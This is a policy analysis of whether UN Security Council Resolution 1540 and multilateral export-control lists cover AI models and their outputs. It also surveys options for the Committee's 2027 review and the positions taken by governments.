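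Paragraph 3 of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". The resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists" and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use these weapons or their means of delivery. Many AI models could arguably be used in this way, but hardly any are covered by such agreements or lists.

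The reference to treaties covers more substances than it first appears to. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it is not on the convention's schedules. The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes and toxins whatever their origin or method of production. If an AI model designed a new poison, the chemical convention would cover the poison as soon as somebody made it for an attack, but would not cover the model.

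The Council referred to national lists but did not say whose list counts. If any country's list were enough, one government could create a duty for the other 192 by listing AI models. That would contradict the sponsors' assurance in 2004 that specific legislation remained a matter for each state. The more natural reading is that each state must control what is on its own list. On that reading, the weights of the most powerful closed models were arguably "related materials" for the United States from January 2025, when it listed them, until the repeal in November 2026.

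### How export rules define technology

Control lists have long covered knowledge as well as goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive civilian goods, defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This information can be technical data, such as plans and formulas, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and European Union law use much the same definition. Under EU rules, an exporter who emails a controlled design abroad, or puts it on a server that someone outside the EU can open, needs the same licence as one who sends it on paper.

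The word "specific" excludes most of what AI models contain. A general account of how a type of machine works needs no licence, but the detailed design that lets a machine reach the performance named on the list probably does. A language model's weights are numbers, not information about any listed product, though a user may be able to get such information by asking the model questions.

Two exemptions remove most of what remains. The first covers information in the public domain, meaning information made available without restrictions on sharing it further. The second covers basic scientific research, which the rules describe as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical aim. American rules contain similar exemptions for published information and fundamental research. Governments had good reasons for both. Requiring a licence to share a textbook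 that is already in libraries would protect nobody, and requiring one for every conference talk would slow medical progress far more than it would hinder terrorists.

These exemptions depend on whether the information has been published, and AI has made publication a less reliable guide to danger. A model that turns a hundred public papers into correct advice for one user may provide real uplift without disclosing anything unpublished. An answer that goes beyond the published material is less clearly exempt, because nobody has made it public. The answers most useful to an attacker may therefore be the most likely to need a licence, but no licensing officer reviews them before the user receives them.

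Many countries also have a "catch-all" control, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the recipient may use the item for a weapon of mass destruction. This control could apply to unlisted software or advice. But it depends on the exporter or officials knowing the purpose, and a user planning an attack has good reason to hide it.

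### Three cases

Suppose a user in one country asks a hosted model in another for help with a microbe on the Australia Group's list. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider exports no software. The answer does cross a border, and it could count as technology or technical assistance if it contained specific, unpublished information about producing a listed item. Officials would then have to decide whether the provider was the exporter, even though no employee wrote or read the answer. Under the American guidance, remote use of software is not an export, but the guidance deals with access to the program and does not settle whether the output is an export. If the user and the provider are in the same country, there is normally no export, and the criminal law under paragraph 2 and any domestic controls the state has adopted apply instead.

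When a developer releases open weights, the model file itself crosses borders, often to thousands of recipients. The developer has published the file, so the public-domain exemption normally applies. Some developers attach terms that forbid harmful uses or limit redistribution, which makes it arguable whether the weights count as published, but the 2025 US rule treated open-weight models as published. A state could still add open weights to its control list, but it would have to override the exemption and find a way to license downloads by anonymous people worldwide.

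The gap between legal status and possible danger is widest for a biological design model that a university posts on a public website. It could clearly help someone develop a weapon, but the researchers have published it, they can often say it came from basic research, and no treaty covers it.

Control lists can cover related software. In 2021 the United States, in line with an Australia Group decision, listed software for DNA synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. That entry was fairly easy to write because the machines were already on the list. A model that only proposes sequences is not tied to a listed machine, so controls begin only when someone tries to order the DNA and a supplier screens the order.

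### Two readings of the gap

Two academic studies of resolution 1540 conclude that it should cover AI, though they disagree about what is missing from it. In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) correctly argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would already count as a means of delivery, and that every provision of the resolution would apply to it.

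Punzi then argues that dual-use technologies seem to fall outside the resolution because its provisions concern things made specifically for proliferation. The resolution's text does not support this. The words "specially designed" appear only in the definition of means of delivery, while related materials are defined as things that "could be used" for a weapon. Control lists consist largely of goods with civilian uses. Dual-use AI falls outside the resolution because nobody has listed it, and a government can add it to its own list without asking the Security Council.

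Punzi also suggests that generative AI could become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading disinformation and destabilising societies. Covering this use of AI would extend the resolution well beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Committee is also unlikely to agree on what counts as dangerous propaganda, since it could not agree on whether its experts should attend regional meetings.

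In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini argues that resolution 1540 does not cover AI-enabled weapons and proposes either updating its text or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies. The study's main example is the use of autonomous drones in Libya in 2020, and it deliberately excludes how AI might help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini is right about drones, because a drone carrying an ordinary explosive is not a weapon of mass destruction, even if it is autonomous. But the claim that the resolution's language does not cover software or any other digital technology goes too far, because control lists include software, and the "technology" on them can be sent by email.

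Nicolini's two remedies differ little in practice. The Security Council changes a resolution by adopting another one, so either remedy, if binding, would need the same votes.

### Resolution 2663 and preparations for the review

The Council has acknowledged technical change several times but has made no binding rules about it. Its resolution 2325 of 2016 encouraged states to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information that could be used for these weapons. Punzi also points to two paragraphs of resolution 2663, adopted in November 2022, that repeat language from 2016. Paragraph 14 calls upon states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when carrying out resolution 1540. Paragraph 15 asks the 1540 Committee to take note, where relevant, of non-state actors' use of such advances.

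Neither passage requires states to regulate AI, and the Committee can take note of something without acting on it. But a government that wants AI on the Committee's agenda can cite the Council's own words, and opponents will find it hard to argue that technology is outside the mandate.

Resolution 2663 also extended the Committee's mandate by ten years, to November 2032, and called for a comprehensive review of implementation by December 2027. The UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the longer mandate in March 2023 and described full implementation as a long-term task. Earlier comprehensive reviews were in 2009, 2016 and 2022, according to the 1540 Committee (2025).

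The Committee's modalities paper, a procedural guide to the 2027 review, appeared on 15 December 2025 (1540 Committee, *What's New?*, 2025). Work to update the implementation matrices has begun, and states had until the end of May 2026 to send new information. Unless some governments volunteered details about AI, the evidence for the review will probably contain little about it.

The Committee also moved its 2026 open briefing, where all UN members can speak, from March to October. UNODA explains that disarmament experts would then already be in New York for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. At the previous open briefing, in October 2025, 42 states and nine organisations made statements, which the Committee published about three weeks later. No public account of the October 2026 briefing seems to have appeared by late November, so it is unclear whether states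 raised AI or agreed on anything about it.

Two smaller projects deal with technology directly. The University of Warwick convened the first, 1540 TechHorizon, in London on 18 September 2025. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* describes a group of British academics and officials who want to study the threats from new technology and how it could help carry out the resolution. At a symposium in June 2026, they discussed AI, autonomous systems, intangible transfers and the sale of technical capabilities as services, and contributors presented proposals for articles. The project could give the review ideas and expertise, but it has no part in the Committee's decisions, and its members all work in one country.

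The second project is the AI tool for export-control officers, which UNODA presented to possible donors in Vancouver in November 2025. Besides recognising controlled items, the tool would help officials improve their procedures and spot signs of proliferation. It could be valuable in a small licensing office where nobody can tell from an invoice whether a valve is on the control list. But like the list, it would not cover dangerous conversations with an AI model. Officials would also have to check its answers and protect exporters' confidential data.

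### What the Committee and individual governments could do

The options differ most in how many governments must agree.

| Option | Who must agree | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| New entries on AI in the implementation matrix | All 15 members of the 1540 Committee | What the Committee records about each state; no new duty |
| A voluntary guide on AI | All 15 members of the 1540 Committee | The advice available to officials who write and apply laws |
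| Additions to control lists | One government for its own list; every member of a supplier group for a shared list | Which items a state has a binding duty to control |
| Outreach to AI companies | A government for companies at home; the Committee for work by its experts | What companies know about the law and whom they can call |
| Assistance to weaker states | The state that asks and a donor | How well existing controls work |
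| A new resolution | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | Potentially the duties of every state |

A matrix entry might record whether a state's law covers technology sent electronically, or whether any office there receives reports from AI companies. Adding such entries would take little work, and donors could see from blank cells where help is needed. Some states would object that an entry in the matrix implies a duty the resolution does not contain. That objection could fail against the entry on electronic transfers, because paragraph 3 already covers listed technology, but it would probably succeed against the entry on company reports.

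States would accept a guide more easily because they would not have to follow it. The Committee adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls, in September 2025. A guide on AI could explain how existing law applies to hosted models and downloads, and suggest wording for a catch-all control on technical assistance. An AI guide is unlikely to appear before the review because the Committee's 2026 programme focuses on applying existing guidance.

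The Committee could also improve its knowledge without new powers. Paragraph 4 of the resolution lets it call on outside expertise, and one of the vacant posts in its Group of Experts could go to a specialist in AI and biology. The Committee would have to approve the appointment, and Security Council Report notes that Russia opposes what it sees as attempts to extend the experts' activities beyond their mandate.

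Additions to control lists are the only option that could create binding duties without a new vote in the Council. Any government can add to its own list. Shared lists take longer to change, and the members of supplier groups decide by consensus. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block changes there. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the Australia Group, so that group is the most likely to agree on an entry for biological design software, but two major powers would have had no say in it. Treaty schedules can change too. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, about 20 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

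A useful entry would have to be narrow. It might cover unpublished models that tests have shown can design more harmful pathogens, and so apply to private transfers of their weights. It would not cover models already on public websites unless governments also changed the public-domain exemption, which would affect science well beyond AI. According to UNODA, officials at the Manila forum in March 2026 warned against relying on lists, saying that how well controls work in practice matters as much as licensing procedures and lists.

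China would probably resist a broad entry. At the March 2026 briefing, its ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the Committee's work but also stressed multilateralism and the legitimate security concerns of all nations (China Daily, 2026). In the same debate, he protested the abuse of export controls. China licenses sensitive exports itself, so it objects to how other countries use the controls. American limits on advanced chips give it strong reason to suspect that a list aimed at terrorists would also restrict Chinese companies.

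Outreach to companies needs no new authority, because paragraph 8 already calls for it. Germany's export-control office has extended such outreach to universities through its Erlangen Initiative, which held its first conference for south-eastern Europe in Albania in May 2026. Albania's deputy defence minister acknowledged there that people in the region still do not understand export controls well enough. Similar events would suit academic groups that publish biological models.

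The Committee's list of national contacts might also help when an AI company finds a suspicious user in another country, because the company's home government could look up whom to contact there. But many of the contacts would be of limited use in an emergency. Haiti's is a diplomat at its UN mission in New York. A review could recommend that states add a police or intelligence contact who can act on a report within hours.

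The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is already working with technology firms. In October 2026 it announced projects on how armed groups misuse AI and on voluntary guidelines for companies, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). All five major nuclear powers have funded the centre that runs these projects. The guidelines cover military AI, not AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Still, the funding suggests that these governments will support research and voluntary standards while they disagree about binding rules.

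Assistance would strengthen physical controls more than controls specific to AI. In February 2026 India trained more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Viet Nam, in the resolution and in trade controls. Botswana and South Africa have compared their export and border controls with each other, and UNODA has proposed a programme for small island states. Countries without an export law need these basics first, because a rule on AI models would do little in a country that doesn't license chemicals. Money is the main constraint, and UN staff cuts have already slowed the translation of documents for the review.

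### The prospects for a new resolution

Unlike a guide or list, a new resolution could, for example, oblige every state to make AI providers report strong signs of a weapons project or to require safeguards on the most capable models. It could also settle whether model weights count as related materials.

The Council discussed AI and international security at a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents. The standards and reporting would be a larger change than the ban, which would add little in law because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means and paragraph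 2 of resolution 1540 extends the prohibition to non-state actors.

The governments with a veto disagreed about how far to regulate AI internationally. White House adviser Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator and said that governments should build their own expertise and share good practice. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on AI controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency arrangements and cross-border cooperation. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

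Britain took a position between the American and French ones. FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for rigorous testing of the most advanced models, more government access to what companies are doing, and preparation for misuse that testing fails to prevent, but does not propose a new resolution. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) calls for the 2027 review to produce clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution's text and direct help to the states that most need it.

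The American and Russian positions rule out an international AI authority more clearly than they rule out a resolution like 1540, which leaves each state to pass its own laws. Even so, recent experience is discouraging. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Council members had tense talks over the wording on new technology before their September 2026 statement on terrorism, the Council's first in five years. The final text left AI out, even though the statement was not binding.

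Countries without permanent seats on the Council have their own concerns. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India told the Council in November 2026 it was gravely concerned about possible misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors, but that technological change must not deepen inequality. States such as Algeria and Pakistan, which accepted the 2004 resolution despite doubts about the Council's method, would probably want all UN members to negotiate any general rules on AI.

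A binding resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction looks unlikely before the review ends. An attack, or a narrowly averted one, could quickly build support for one, as the September 2001 attacks did for resolution 1540. A modest recommendation on technical assistance and electronic transfers is more realistic for 2027, because it would apply duties states have already accepted.

### AI in the chemical, nuclear and biological treaties

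The bodies that oversee the weapons treaties can also study AI without waiting for the Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has gone furthest, held a global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024. Its scientific advisers then set up a temporary working group on AI. The group can advise on whether inspections and the schedules of chemicals need to change, but the member states decide.

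The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly treats AI as a tool. Its inspectors have used machine learning to help sort through surveillance footage from nuclear sites, and it held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025. Its safeguards track nuclear material, so they work the same way whether or not a thief has used AI. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) covers the latest round of Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, where AI also came up.

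The Biological Weapons Convention needs technical advice the most but is the least equipped to get it, since it has no inspectorate and only a small support unit. Since 2023 a working group of its parties has discussed a permanent mechanism to review advances in science, and it nearly reached an agreement in December 2024. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention's next review conference is due no later than 2027, the same year as the review of resolution 1540. If the parties created a scientific body there, the 1540 Committee could use that body's assessments of biological AI models without first settling the dispute over its own experts.
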